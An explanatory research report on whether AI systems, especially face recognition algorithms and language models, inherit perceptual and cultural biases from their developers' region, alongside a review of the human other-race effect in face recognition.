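# Do AI Models Inherit Their Developers' Perceptual and Cultural Vantage Points?

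## What it means for a model to inherit a vantage point

People generally recognise faces of their own race more accurately than faces of other races, largely because of the faces they saw growing up. An AI system also has a history of experience. Its developers work in a particular country, gather more photographs or text from some places than others, and decide what counts as a good answer. A vantage point here means what a person or system perceives well or badly, and judges good or bad, because of where its experience came from. The question is whether AI systems inherit theirs from the region where their developers work.

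A test of commercial face recognition suggests that models might inherit their developers' vantage points. *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2018) tested whether four commercial services could tell if two photographs showed the same person, using deliberately hard pairs. Amazon's service was right on 90.45% of Caucasian pairs and 84.87% of Asian pairs. The service from Baidu, a Chinese company, was right on 89.13% and 90.27%. Each did better on the faces more common in its home region. But all four services did worse on African faces than on Caucasian ones, and Baidu's accuracy fell by more than eleven percentage points.

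*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared how ten language models from Chinese companies, ten from American companies, and thousands of people in both countries answered two surveys of moral views. Both the Chinese and the American models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, which is evidence against the idea that models take their moral values from their makers' country.

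### How origin could enter a model

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in a huge collection of text by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. In post-training, developers train it further on smaller, more carefully chosen material. This includes preference tuning, which pushes the model towards answers that human raters prefer or that follow written rules. Training for face recognition networks is usually simpler. Engineers train them on photographs with identity labels until two photographs of the same person produce similar outputs and photographs of different people do not.

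A model could inherit a vantage point from the make-up and language of its pretraining data, the people who rate its answers, another model it is distilled from, or its developer's choices and legal duties.

The most obvious way a model can inherit a vantage point is through the make-up of its training data. The three common face training sets that Wang and colleagues examined were 74% to 85% Caucasian. Text collections are imbalanced too. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models, for writing that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language portion. Only 12% of those came from known government or news sites, and the rest came from elsewhere on the web, where any company's crawler can collect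 them. The researchers then gave Llama 2, an American model, extra pretraining on state-scripted news. After 6,400 examples, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's government were more favourable than the unaltered model's almost 80% of the time.

Language has its own place in the list because the user chooses it, but it is hard to separate from data, since much of the text in a language comes from where its speakers live. Waight and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, from the American company OpenAI, gave more favourable answers about Chinese politics in Chinese than in English. A later audit asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 38 countries. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports that answers in the local language favoured those in power more where the media were less open. The same model can therefore lean differently depending on the language,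 and the location of its developer's headquarters explains none of that difference.

Raters' opinions enter a model's training after pretraining. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built eleven training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They then trained three models on these sets by several standard methods, including one that rewards a preferred answer over a rejected one. On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the mix, so a 70% majority in the data became a larger one in their answers. The lean also carried over, more weakly, to questions outside the training. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to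 the original proportions. The experiment demonstrates a mechanism and suggests that a modest imbalance among raters could matter, but the groups were all American, so it doesn't show how far real rating staff differ by country.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Liu and colleagues made pairs of teachers with opposite leanings and had them answer ordinary test questions, including school mathematics problems but no opinion questions. Students trained on those answers still moved towards their own teacher's side. Every student model showed the effect, though it was weakest in Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that was trained on answers from Llama, an American model. Distillation can therefore carry a vantage point from one country's models to another's without anyone intending it. This may already have happened. *Residual-as-Teacher*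 (2026) notes that distillation was an important part of training the Chinese model DeepSeek, and that OpenAI alleges ChatGPT was a teacher.

Finally, developers deliberately shape how their models respond, and governments can require them to. The Chinese government requires domestic language models to embed socialist values, as Haslett and colleagues point out, while in the United States company leaders decide what counts as help and harm. Waight and colleagues give two American examples. xAI acknowledged that a change to its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a particular political topic, and Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate pictures. Such interventions can be narrow. A rule about political speech may not change a model's answers about divorce or euthanasia, so a survey of everyday morals could miss its effect.

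### Why the developer's location is often a stand-in

Researchers who test commercial systems usually know where a company is based but rarely know what data it trained on. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested 189 face recognition algorithms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some algorithms from China did unusually well on East Asian faces, as in a smaller comparison from 2011. The NIST team treated the developer's location as a proxy for the racial make-up of the training data, but stated that they had not analysed cause and effect or trained any of the algorithms.

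A developer's location doesn't always predict which faces its model recognizes best. CASIA-WebFace, a widely used training set, comes from the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, yet Wang and colleagues put it at 84.5% Caucasian and 2.6% Asian. They trained a network on it, also in Beijing, and it was 92.15% accurate on Caucasian faces and 83.98% accurate on Asian faces, the opposite of what location alone would suggest. When they trained the same kind of network on a racially balanced set of similar size, the gap shrank from about eight points to about three.

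Changing the training data while keeping the same network is a cleaner experiment than comparing commercial products from different regions. In *Multidimensional Face Representation in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Reveals the Mechanism*, Tian, Xie and colleagues (2021) started with a network that had been trained mostly on photographs of white people and did better on white faces. When they retrained it with more Asian faces, the advantage reversed, though the developers' location had not changed. Regional differences between commercial products may therefore come from the training data, with region mattering only because it affects which photographs are easy to collect.

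### Two kinds of face matching error

A face recognition system turns each photograph into a list of numbers, then compares two lists to produce a similarity score. The operator sets a decision threshold, and the system treats pairs that score at or above it as the same person. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score at or above the threshold, which on a phone lets a stranger in. A false non-match occurs when two photographs of the same person score below it, which locks the owner out. The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that produce a false match, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that produce a false non-match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

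The two kinds of error also have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false non-matches depend strongly on photo quality, so poor lighting of dark-skinned people can produce a racial gap by itself. False match rates differ between groups even with good photographs, and one possible cause is that some groups were scarce in the training images. The false match rate is therefore more useful for tracing a model's vantage point back to its experience.

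A single accuracy figure can hide differences in how well an algorithm recognizes faces from different groups. In *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms*, Cavazos, Phillips and colleagues (2019) tested four algorithms. In all four, a fixed threshold gave more false matches among East Asian faces than among Caucasian faces. One of the newer algorithms scored above 0.999 for both groups on a summary measure that averages over all thresholds, where 1.0 is perfect. But at the strict thresholds that operators commonly choose, it was more accurate on Caucasian faces.

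This report uses the race labels of the studies it cites, and their meaning varies between studies. Grother and colleagues had race labels only for American police photographs and otherwise used country of birth. Wang and colleagues selected Asian and Indian faces by nationality. For Caucasian and African faces, they used estimates from Face++, one of the services they were testing, and checked some doubtful cases by hand. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) describe racial taxonomies as socially constructed and use theirs only for measurement.

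### Telling a regional effect from a shared one

Suppose system A comes from the region where group X lives, and system B from the region where group Y lives. Each has to recognise faces from both groups. The scores below are invented.

| Invented example: the gap reverses | Group X | Group Y | Gap (X minus Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95% | 90% | +5 points |
| System B | 91% | 94% | −3 points |

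The interaction is the difference between the two gaps, 5 − (−3) = 8 points. It measures how much one group's advantage over the other depends on the system. The main effect of group is the average gap, (5 − 3) / 2 = 1 point, so almost everything of interest in this table is in the interaction.

| Invented example: the gap is shared | Group X | Group Y | Gap (X minus Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95% | 85% | +10 points |
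| System B | 93% | 84% | +9 points |

Now the interaction is 10 − 9 = 1 point, and the main effect is 9.5 points. Both systems, including the one from group Y's region, do much better on group X.

Only a gap that reverses between the two systems points to the developer's region. If the photographs of group Y were worse, both systems would lose accuracy on them, and the loss would cancel when one gap is subtracted from the other. If A were the better system overall, that advantage would cancel too. The subtraction leaves only the effect of pairing a particular system with a particular group. But one system per region is weak evidence, because two companies differ in many ways besides location. A convincing test needs several systems from each region, and even that would not show which route produced the pattern.

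An interaction does not require a full reversal. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the gap between Caucasian and Asian faces was 5.58 points for Amazon and −1.14 for Baidu, an interaction of 6.72. Face++, also Chinese, had a gap of 1.43 points in Amazon's direction, which still leaves an interaction of 4.15 between Amazon and Face++. Reversals are stronger evidence, though, because they show up whether you compare error ratios or subtract percentages, while the size of a smaller interaction depends on which you use. In the invented table with the shared gap, system A makes three times as many errors on group Y as on group X, and system B about 2.3 times as many, so comparing ratios shows a larger difference between the systems than subtracting percentages does.

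The same calculation works for values if similarity to people's answers replaces accuracy. On the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, Haslett and colleagues estimated a main effect of −0.30, meaning that models resembled American respondents more than Chinese ones, and an interaction of only 0.03. American models were therefore closer to American than to Chinese respondents by about 0.315, and Chinese models by about 0.285. The other survey, on moral foundations, showed no evidence of an interaction.

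Two systems that show the same gap may both have inherited it. Systems A and B may have trained on the same collection, four-fifths of it from group X, or B may have been trained on A's outputs. In either case, both have group X's vantage point, and comparing them cannot reveal it without a third system that has a different history. This may have happened with image generators. Wei and colleagues produced 56,000 faces with four Western and four Chinese generators. Most of the eight over-represented White-coded faces relative to the world's population, and the Chinese generators' results were broadly similar to those of the Western ones.

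A gap shared by several models can also come from the measurement. On the moral foundations survey, even the average of the Chinese participants' answers was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese participants, so some lean towards Americans would appear even if the models had no slant. Haslett and colleagues found that each of the twenty models leaned considerably further than the Chinese average did. This makes it more plausible that the models share a slanted source, but it doesn't identify that source.

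Much research on bias in AI compares a model's performance across groups without comparing models from different places. Cavazos and colleagues use "race bias" for any difference in accuracy by the race of the face, and reserve "other-race effect" for an interaction between the race of the face and the origin of the algorithm. They observe that work on algorithms has mostly measured race bias. *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance*, for example, reports that Western-built software read emotions more accurately on Western faces than on Eastern ones. That result fits a Western vantage point, but it fits equally well if the Eastern expressions in the test photographs were harder to read. Running East Asian software on the same photographs would help distinguish the two explanations.

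## Why people recognise faces of their own race better

People recognise faces of their own race better than faces of other races, which psychologists call the other-race effect. The idea that an AI system could have a vantage point is based on this effect, so its cause in people matters for machines. A machine that learns from photographs could acquire the effect too if it comes from the faces people have seen, but there is less reason to expect this if it comes from how people feel about other groups. Most of the evidence suggests that experience causes the effect. However, childhood experience seems to matter far more than later experience, and the amount of contact people report having with other races is a surprisingly poor predictor of the effect.

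### Measuring the effect

Most studies use an old/new memory test. Stelter, Simon and colleagues (2023) report one version in *Real-life outgroup exposure, self-reported outgroup contact and the other-race effect*. Participants looked at 36 White and 36 Black faces for two seconds each. They then saw 72 faces of each race, half of them new, and said whether they had seen each one before. Saying yes to an old face is a hit, and saying yes to a new face is a false alarm.

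Someone who says yes to every face gets a perfect hit rate without recognising anyone, so psychologists combine the two rates into a score called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. A person who is guessing scores 0. A person with 80% hits and 20% false alarms scores about 1.7, and one with 75% hits and 30% false alarms scores about 1.2.

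*Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) combined 39 articles covering 4,996 people. Participants were 1.4 times more likely to recognise a face they had seen if it was of their own race, and 1.56 times more likely to falsely recognise a new face if it was of another race. The effect accounted for 15% of the variability in scores such as d′. Lee and Penrod's 2022 meta-analysis of 234 studies and 24,937 participants found an effect of about the same size, according to *The Impact of Minority Status on the Cross-Race Effect* (Töredi, Mansour and colleagues). White participants showed a larger effect than Asian participants, and about 59% of the studies tested White participants, so the average may overstate the effect for everyone else.

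Matching tests take most of the memory out of the task. They present two photographs and ask whether both show the same person, as a face recognition system has to decide. Wang, Laming and Andrews (2022), in *Covariation in the recognition of own-race and other-race faces*, gave such a test to 70 White and 70 Asian participants. Averaging the same-person and different-person trials gives these accuracies:

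| | White faces | Asian faces | Gap (White minus Asian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White participants | 76.5% | 60.5% | +16 points |
| Asian participants | 72% | 71.5% | +0.5 points |

The interaction is 15.5 points, which is a clear other-race effect. Yet the Asian participants, taken alone, would seem to have no own-race advantage. It appears only when their scores are compared with the White participants' scores, perhaps because the White photographs in the test were easier for everyone. In a second task, participants sorted photographs into piles, one pile per person, and both groups made more piles for faces of the other race. White participants made 7.5 piles for Asian faces and 5.8 for White faces, while Asian participants made 6.5 for White faces and 5.3 for Asian faces.

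In some studies, people of both races instead remember the same race's faces better. In the old/new test above, the 69 White participants and the 58 Black participants both remembered White faces better than Black faces, and the size of this difference did not vary significantly between the two groups. The White faces may have been easier to remember. Another possible explanation is that Black Americans, who live in a mostly White country, have had plenty of practice with White faces.

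### How experience could produce the effect

According to the contact hypothesis, the other-race effect comes from having more experience with own-race faces. The perceptual expertise account adds that this experience tunes the visual features we use to the faces we see most, so those features work less well for other faces.

The tuning seems to start in the first year of life. Kelly and colleagues helped establish the pattern in 2007, and *A Mechanistic Approach to Cross-Domain Perceptual Narrowing* describes it by age. At three months, infants can tell individuals apart within several racial groups. At six months, Caucasian infants can still tell Asian faces apart, but not African American ones. By nine months, infants can tell only own-race faces apart. Psychologists call this perceptual narrowing. In *Perceptual Training Prevents the Emergence of the Other Race Effect during Infancy*,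 Heron-Delaney, Anzures and colleagues (2011) exposed Caucasian infants to other-race faces during this period, and the other-race effect did not emerge.

Whether infants lose an ability is less certain. Chien, Wang and Huang (2016), in *Developing the Own-Race Advantage in 4-, 6-, and 9-Month-Old Taiwanese Infants*, used photographs cropped to an oval and found that four-month-olds could already tell Taiwanese faces apart but not Caucasian or Filipino ones. They suggest that infants get better at familiar faces rather than worse at unfamiliar ones. Both explanations attribute the advantage to experience. Differences in the photographs may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *The development of the own-race advantage in school-age children* notes that studies with cropped faces tend to find an own-race advantage at three or four months, while a group of studies with full faces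 put its onset between three and nine months.

Practice with one group's faces may not carry over to another's because the features that best distinguish individuals seem to differ between races. A child who grows up among one group learns the features that distinguish its members, and these may be less useful for telling apart members of another group. Meissner and Brigham found little support for the earlier idea that faces in some races vary less. Measurements of Japanese, Black and White faces showed no difference in physical variability.

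The psychologist Tim Valentine turned this into a geometric model called face space in 1991. Each face is a point, and the distance between two points represents how different the faces look. The dimensions are the features, or combinations of features, that a person has learned to use.

An invented example with two features shows what tuning does. Suppose two own-race faces differ by 4 units on feature A and 1 unit on feature B, while two other-race faces differ by 1 unit on A and 4 on B. Physically, both pairs are √(4² + 1²) ≈ 4.1 units apart. Now suppose the viewer has learned to rely on A and counts differences on B at only a quarter of their size. The own-race pair is still about 4.0 units apart, but the other-race pair is only √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 units apart. Other-race faces are therefore closer together in this viewer's face space, even though they differ physically as much as own-race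 faces do. A new other-race face is then more likely to be close to one the viewer remembers and be wrongly recognised, which is a false alarm.

Shoura, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the neural representations underlying other-race face perception*, looked for this crowding in the brain. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 20 East Asian and 20 White adults as they looked at 60 faces, and trained a classifier to tell from the recordings which of two faces a person was seeing. It was more accurate when both faces were of the viewer's own race. When the researchers converted this accuracy into distances between faces, own-race faces were farther apart than other-race faces, by 2.78% for East Asian participants and 1.44% for White participants. These differences are small, and the researchers describe the distances as a coarse measure. But participants with a larger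 own-race advantage in the recordings also tended to have a larger one on face memory tests, with a correlation of 0.41 after controlling for their race.

The same researchers used the recordings to reconstruct pictures of what participants had seen. Other volunteers compared two reconstructions of each face, one from each group's recordings. The reconstructions from other-race viewers looked younger, more expressive and more typical of their race. In 2025, Shoura, Walther and Nestor, from the same laboratory, got a similar result using people's judgements of how similar faces were. According to the Psychonomic Society's *The case of the missing information*, they used an image generator to produce realistic faces containing only the information viewers had relied on. These faces also looked younger than the originals. People may therefore see a distorted version of an other-race face, as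 well as a less detailed one.

Töredi, Mah and colleagues found no crowding of other-race faces in either of the two experiments in *Differences between the perception and the recognition of cross-race faces*. They asked people to pick out the faces most similar to a target, and built face spaces from their choices. In the second experiment, Caucasian participants remembered Caucasian faces better than Chinese ones, yet judged the Caucasian faces to be more alike. The researchers suggest that the own-race advantage may arise in memory rather than in perception. That is hard to reconcile with the matching and sorting results, which show the advantage in tasks that need little memory. Choosing similar faces at leisure may also draw on different information from identifying someone. For now, crowding is a plausible mechanism with mixed support.

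### When contact helps

If experience causes the effect, people who have more contact with another race should recognise its members better. They do, but only slightly. Meissner and Brigham found an average correlation of 0.13 between self-reported contact and recognition of other-race faces. Singh et al. (2021), in *Does Cross-Race Contact Improve Cross-Race Face Perception?*, added twenty years of studies and found a correlation of −0.15 between contact and the size of the effect. Contact therefore explains only about 2% of the differences between people, which is the square of either correlation.

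Poor measurement accounts for some of this. Meissner and Brigham describe a study that tested the same people twice, two days apart, and found that the sizes of a person's other-race effect on the two days correlated only 0.21. Such an unreliable measure can't correlate strongly with anything else. If that figure is typical, even a perfect record of someone's contact with other races could not correlate with the measured effect at more than about √0.21 ≈ 0.46.

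People may also misremember how much contact they have had. Stelter and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in six studies with 2,660 participants by estimating exposure from the racial make-up of the places where people lived and, in one study, from two weeks of GPS tracking. None of these estimates was related to the other-race effect. Four of the 30 self-report measures of contact correlated with it, but only very weakly. Some of the studies were too small to detect a weak relationship, but together the results make it unlikely that everyday exposure in adulthood has much influence on the effect.

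Childhood exposure seems to have a different effect. *A critical period for faces* (McKone, Wan and colleagues, 2019) tested 373 young adults at Australian universities. Many had lived among a different mix of people as children than as adults, so the study could separate the effects of contact at different ages. Participants took memory tests with own-group and other-group faces, and reported the make-up of their school classes, friends and neighbourhoods during primary school (ages 5 to 12), secondary school (12 to 18) and adulthood.

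| Age at contact | Correlations in the predicted direction | Individually significant in that direction | Chance of the whole pattern if contact had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 12 | 20 of 20 | 13 | below 0.000001 |
| 12 to 18 | 13 of 16 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Adult | 19 of 29 | 1 | 0.119 |

The other-race effect disappeared in people who had enough contact with the other race at primary school. Adults who had moved from Asia to Australia for university showed no improvement with time, although some had been there for five years. Contact with friends made no more difference than contact with classmates or neighbours. The researchers compare the effect of age to language learning, where a child who moves to France picks up a native accent but an adult rarely does.

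The study relied on people's memories of primary school and didn't assign anyone to a school. The cut-off at about age 12 is approximate, since a small effect of teenage contact would also fit the data. But faulty memory probably doesn't explain the main result. Memories of primary school should be the least accurate, yet only those reports predicted the effect. Reports of contact in adulthood were accurate enough to predict participants' willingness to marry someone of the other race.

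Adoption studies come closer to an experiment, because children do not choose where they grow up. In two of these studies, the faces around a child mattered more than the child's own race. Sangrigoli and colleagues (2005) tested adults who had been born in Korea and adopted by European families between about three and nine years of age. These adults recognised Caucasian faces better than Korean ones, a full reversal of the usual effect. In the other study, which Wong, Stephen and Keeble (2020) describe in *The Own-Race Bias for Face Recognition in a Multiracial Society*, East Asian children adopted into Europe before the age of about two had no significant advantage for either group. These children changed less than the Korean adults even though they moved earlier, perhaps because they were only 6 to 14 when tested and had spent fewer years among European faces.

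Differences in whom people actually meet explain why studies of multiracial societies seem to contradict each other. Wong and colleagues tested Chinese, Malay and Indian Malaysians and a group of British exchange students. When the photographs showed only the inner face, participants recognised faces from their own group better than those from many of the other groups. Growing up in a diverse country had not removed the effect, but people in such a country can still spend most of their time with their own group. On a five-point scale, the Chinese Malaysians rated their contact with Chinese people at 4.6 and with Malay people at only 2.5.

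The own-race advantage disappeared when Wong and colleagues left the hair and outline of the face in the photographs. It disappeared for the British students too, so Malaysia's diversity cannot be the reason. Hair helped people mainly with other-race faces, probably because they could use it when they had difficulty with the eyes, noses and mouths. Studies that include hair may therefore underestimate the advantage.

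In *Multi-cultural cities reduce disadvantages in recognizing naturalistic images of other-race faces*, Zhou, Mondloch and colleagues (2022) tested 120 White and East Asian adults in multiracial Toronto, mostly White St. Catharines, and Taichung, Taiwan. The own-race advantage was smaller in people from Toronto. White and East Asian participants who had grown up there reported much more contact with each other's group than people in the other two cities did. The Malaysian participants lacked this contact.

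Adults can still get better at recognising faces of other races, but apparently they need to practise. Being told repeatedly who is who seems to teach them more than living among people of another race. McKone and colleagues cite training in which several thousand trials with feedback produced some improvement. Meissner and Brigham describe one study in which an hour of visual training reduced the own-race bias, and another in which the benefit of training was gone a week later. Singh et al. likewise found that the bias was most strongly linked to contact with other races in studies that manipulated contact experimentally.

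### Sorting people by race instead of telling them apart

The main rival explanation is the social categorisation account, which holds that people can tell other-race faces apart but often don't try. They notice a person's race first, categorise the person by it, and pay little attention to what makes the face individual. With members of their own group, they skip this step and look at the individual.

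The best evidence that social grouping affects face recognition comes from experiments that change group membership without changing the faces. Kloth, Shields and Rhodes (2014) review several in *On the Other Side of the Fence*. In one, White American students remembered White faces less well when the faces were labelled as students from a rival university. Visual experience cannot explain the difference, because the labels were arbitrary. In a later experiment, researchers showed White and Black faces together, grouped on the screen by university rather than race. The other-race effect disappeared, and students remembered faces from their own university better, whatever their race.

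Kloth and colleagues tried to reproduce the second result with 40 Asian and 40 European Australian students, but failed. Students remembered own-race faces better (a d′ of 0.68 against 0.52) however the researchers arranged the faces, and university labels made no difference to memory. Eye tracking showed that students looked more at faces from their own university, yet they remembered those faces no better, which counts against attributing the effect to attention.

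Wang, Laming and Andrews also tested the social account. They found that participants who matched own-race faces well tended to match other-race faces well too, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.62. These correlations should be weak if people process own-race and other-race faces in fundamentally different ways. Asian and White participants also found many of the same pairs hard. Participants did not consistently spend longer on own-race faces, which they might have done if they were trying harder with them.

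These correlations could reflect general ability or effort. The researchers reply that if general ability explained them, people who were better at recognising two photographs as one person should also have been better at telling two people apart. The two skills were not correlated, even though each carried over from one race to another. But some people may be readier to answer "same", which would make them better at the first task and worse at the second for faces of every race, and this weakens the reply. The correlations are evidence against two entirely separate ways of processing faces, but motivation could still play some part.

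How much motivation contributes may depend on the society. Meissner and Brigham found no relationship between racial attitudes and memory for other-race faces, and willingness to marry someone of the other race did not predict the effect in Australia either. McKone and colleagues point out that Asian and Caucasian Australians have similar economic status, and think motivation may add to the effect where groups are less equal, as in the United States. Töredi and colleagues make the related argument that minorities see majority faces all the time and also have strong practical reasons to tell them apart. Exposure and motivation could both help explain why Black Americans recognise White faces so well, but researchers can rarely separate the two in real societies.

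### Artificial races

Invented faces avoid that problem because nobody has seen them before. In *Controlled Learning Histories with Artificial Races Induce an Other-Race–Like Recognition Effect*, Sanchez, Martin and Soto (2026) generated "alien" races whose members varied about as much as real people do. Some participants learned to name 25 faces from race A, others learned only to sort faces by whether they belonged to race B, and a third group did both. On a later memory test, this third group was better at recognising faces from race A and worse at recognising faces from race B.

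Practice at sorting faces by race seems to make individuals harder to recognise, even when the races are imaginary and carry no status. Categorisation may therefore matter, as the social account holds, but not because of the motives it proposes. This makes categorisation another kind of learned experience. It also helps explain why exposure alone does so little for adults, who may spend much of it noticing which group someone belongs to.

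It is unclear what the training changes. *Learning History Modulates Recognition but Produces Limited Changes in Feature Use* (McCarthy, Martin and colleagues, 2026) used the same method and then tried to identify which features people relied on. Over 500 trials per race, participants chose which of two slightly altered faces looked more like a target they knew. The features they used hardly differed between races whose faces they had learned to name, learned to sort or never seen, although their recognition memory did differ. This is evidence against the claim that experience works by changing which features we use. It may not rule the claim out, because a short course of training is very different from a childhood of experience, and people may recognise a familiar target differently from a stranger.

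In ordinary photographs, the ways in which individuals differ from one another vary between racial groups. In *Independent Control of Race and Identity Information*, Soto and Martin (2026) removed this difference by using 3D models to give Caucasian, Asian and African faces exactly the same identity information, so that only the shape typical of each race varied. The other-race effect disappeared, but people were still quicker or more accurate at judging the race of other-race faces, an advantage known to accompany the effect.

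If the result holds up, an unfamiliar racial appearance is not enough to make a face hard to recognise, and the difficulty comes from individuals differing in ways the viewer has not learned to use, as the perceptual expertise account would predict. The result also counts against the simplest version of the social account, because people still readily categorised the faces by race and remembered them just as well. But the experiment found no difference, which a weak test can also produce, and both it and the alien-race experiments were conference posters in May 2026. They need repeating with more people and other sets of faces.

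### What this predicts for a learning machine

If the experience account is right, a machine can develop something like the other-race effect without any feelings about groups, if it is trained to tell individuals apart using many more examples from one group than from another. The group it recognises best should then depend on the mix of its training photographs. It should make more false matches in the rarer group, and that group's faces should lie closer together in the network's internal face space, which researchers can measure. The loss of accuracy should be smaller for groups whose members differ from one another in much the same ways as members of the common group do.

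The training task should matter too. Face recognition networks train on identity labels, which resembles the naming task that helped people recognise race A faces. A model trained on captioned pictures could learn differently. If the captions named individuals from one group but mentioned only the ethnicity of people from another, the model might learn to sort people in the second group by ethnicity but not to tell them apart. This is a guess based on the alien-race experiment, which did not test it.

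Other explanations of the human effect apply less easily to neural networks. A network has no race, so the nearest equivalent to its "own" group is the one most common in its training data. Training also applies the same rule to every photograph, so no group gets less effort because it is considered less important. The most common group has more influence only because it appears more often.

The critical period has no obvious counterpart in neural networks, since engineers can resume training a finished network at any time. Retraining reversed the advantage for white faces in Tian and colleagues' network, but the students who moved to Australia as adults showed no such change after up to five years. A model's vantage point may therefore be much easier to change than a person's.

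## Face recognition systems built in East Asia and in the West

Face recognition offers unusually direct evidence on whether models reflect the region where they were developed, because NIST tests algorithms from many countries on the same photographs. In its 2006 and 2019 tests, some East Asian algorithms did better on East Asian faces, relative to Caucasian ones, than Western algorithms did. But several Chinese algorithms in the 2019 test showed no such benefit, and NIST never saw the photographs the developers trained on.

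### Thirteen algorithms from 2006

Psychologists have studied the other-race effect in people since at least 1969. Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011), in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, knew of no earlier study of whether an algorithm's accuracy on a group depends on where its developers work. Their data came from the Face Recognition Vendor Test 2006, a NIST competition open to companies and universities worldwide. Five of the algorithms came from East Asia (two from China, two from Japan and one from Korea) and eight from the West (four from Germany, two from France and two from the United States). Each algorithm compared photographs taken under studio lighting with photographs taken in places such as corridors, and gave every pair a similarity score. All the algorithms predate the deep neural networks used in face recognition today.

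The researchers combined each region's algorithms into one. Developers use different scales for their scores, so simply adding the scores would let the algorithm with the largest numbers dominate. For each algorithm k, the researchers therefore subtracted the median score and divided by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance of a score from the median. Then they added up the results:

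fused score = Σ (score_k − median_k) / MAD_k

Suppose one algorithm has a median of 40 and a MAD of 5, and gives a pair a score of 60. Another has a median of 0.2 and a MAD of 0.1, and gives the same pair 0.5. They contribute 4 and 3, so the fused score is 7.

The larger of the study's two comparisons used every available pair of people aged 18 to 35:

| | Same-person pairs | Different-person pairs | Total |
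|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian faces | 4,858 | 200,256 | 205,114 |
| Caucasian faces | 13,812 | 3,345,592 | 3,359,404 |

At low false match rates, the Western algorithm was more accurate on Caucasian faces than on East Asian ones, and the East Asian algorithm showed the reverse. This reversal was clearest at the lowest false match rates, which security systems use. There was also a smaller overall advantage for East Asian faces.

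Two features of the comparison weaken this evidence. At the strictest setting on the researchers' charts, a false match rate of 0.01%, the 200,256 different-person East Asian pairs yield only about 20 false matches, so a few unusual pairs could change the result. The fused results also don't show how much the individual algorithms agreed, and one or two with a strong regional bias could have produced much of the pattern. NIST's 2019 report avoids averaging over algorithms for a similar reason, comparing the practice to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami.

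Phillips and colleagues also compared the fused algorithms with people. They selected 40 East Asian and 40 Caucasian face pairs of medium difficulty and matched the two sets for sex and age. In each set, half the pairs showed the same person. At a university in Dallas, 16 Caucasian and 10 East Asian students looked at each pair for two seconds and rated on a five-point scale how sure they were that it showed the same person.

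The measure for the algorithms was the area under the curve (AUC), which averages over all possible thresholds. A perfect algorithm scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. For the students, the researchers estimated the same quantity from the hit rate H (the share of same-person pairs that a student called the same) and the false match rate F:

A′ = 1/2 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F))

A student with 80% hits and 20% false matches scores about 0.88.

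The students showed the usual other-race effect. Caucasian students did much better on Caucasian faces, and East Asian students did slightly better on East Asian faces. An interaction this large between the student's race and the face's race would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. Both algorithms did better on Caucasian faces, but the gap was far larger for the Western one. An algorithm's origin therefore affected the size of the gap but not its direction. The race of the face also affected the algorithms' accuracy more than the students'.

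### Why the shared advantage changed sides

East Asian faces were easier overall in the large comparison, and Caucasian faces were easier in the small one. Phillips and colleagues think this is mainly because the two comparisons covered different false match rates.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that at a false match rate of 0.1%, an algorithm correctly accepts 70% of same-person pairs for East Asian faces and 60% for Caucasian faces. At a false match rate of 10%, it accepts 90% and 97%. The algorithm then does better on East Asian faces at the stricter setting and worse on them at the looser one. AUC averages over false match rates from 0 to 100%, so rates below 0.1% make up a thousandth of the range and hardly affect the score. The small comparison could not have measured performance at such low rates, because it had 20 different-person pairs for each race and the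 lowest nonzero false match rate it could detect was therefore 1 in 20, or 5%.

The small comparison was also the only one to match the pairs for sex and age. Matching is unlikely to explain the different results, though, because an earlier study of the same competition used matched pairs and still found an advantage for East Asian faces.

The Caucasian photographs in the small set may also have been easier. The students did slightly better on them too, although that difference was not statistically significant. Chance could also explain the advantage, because with 20 same-person pairs per race, a single pair can change the AUC by up to 0.05. The selection of pairs could have had an effect as well, because "medium difficulty" meant that roughly half of the competition's algorithms had judged the pair correctly. The direction of the shared advantage is therefore not very informative. The Western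 algorithm leaned further towards Caucasian faces in both comparisons, which is more informative, although the same thirteen algorithms produced both results.

### What the developers trained on

Phillips and colleagues could not establish why the two fused algorithms differed. Developers had submitted finished programs, without source code or training photographs, and several were proprietary.

The researchers did know that every team had taken part in the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, a NIST project that ran two years before the competition. This gave all the teams access to its photographs, which were 70% Caucasian and 22% East Asian, and the researchers think they probably all used them to prepare. If the East Asian teams had also trained on their own collections with more East Asian faces, their algorithms would have been trained on both groups, while the Western algorithms would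 have been trained mostly on Caucasian faces. The researchers compare the East Asian algorithms' training to the experience of the East Asian students in Dallas, who lived in a mostly Caucasian city.

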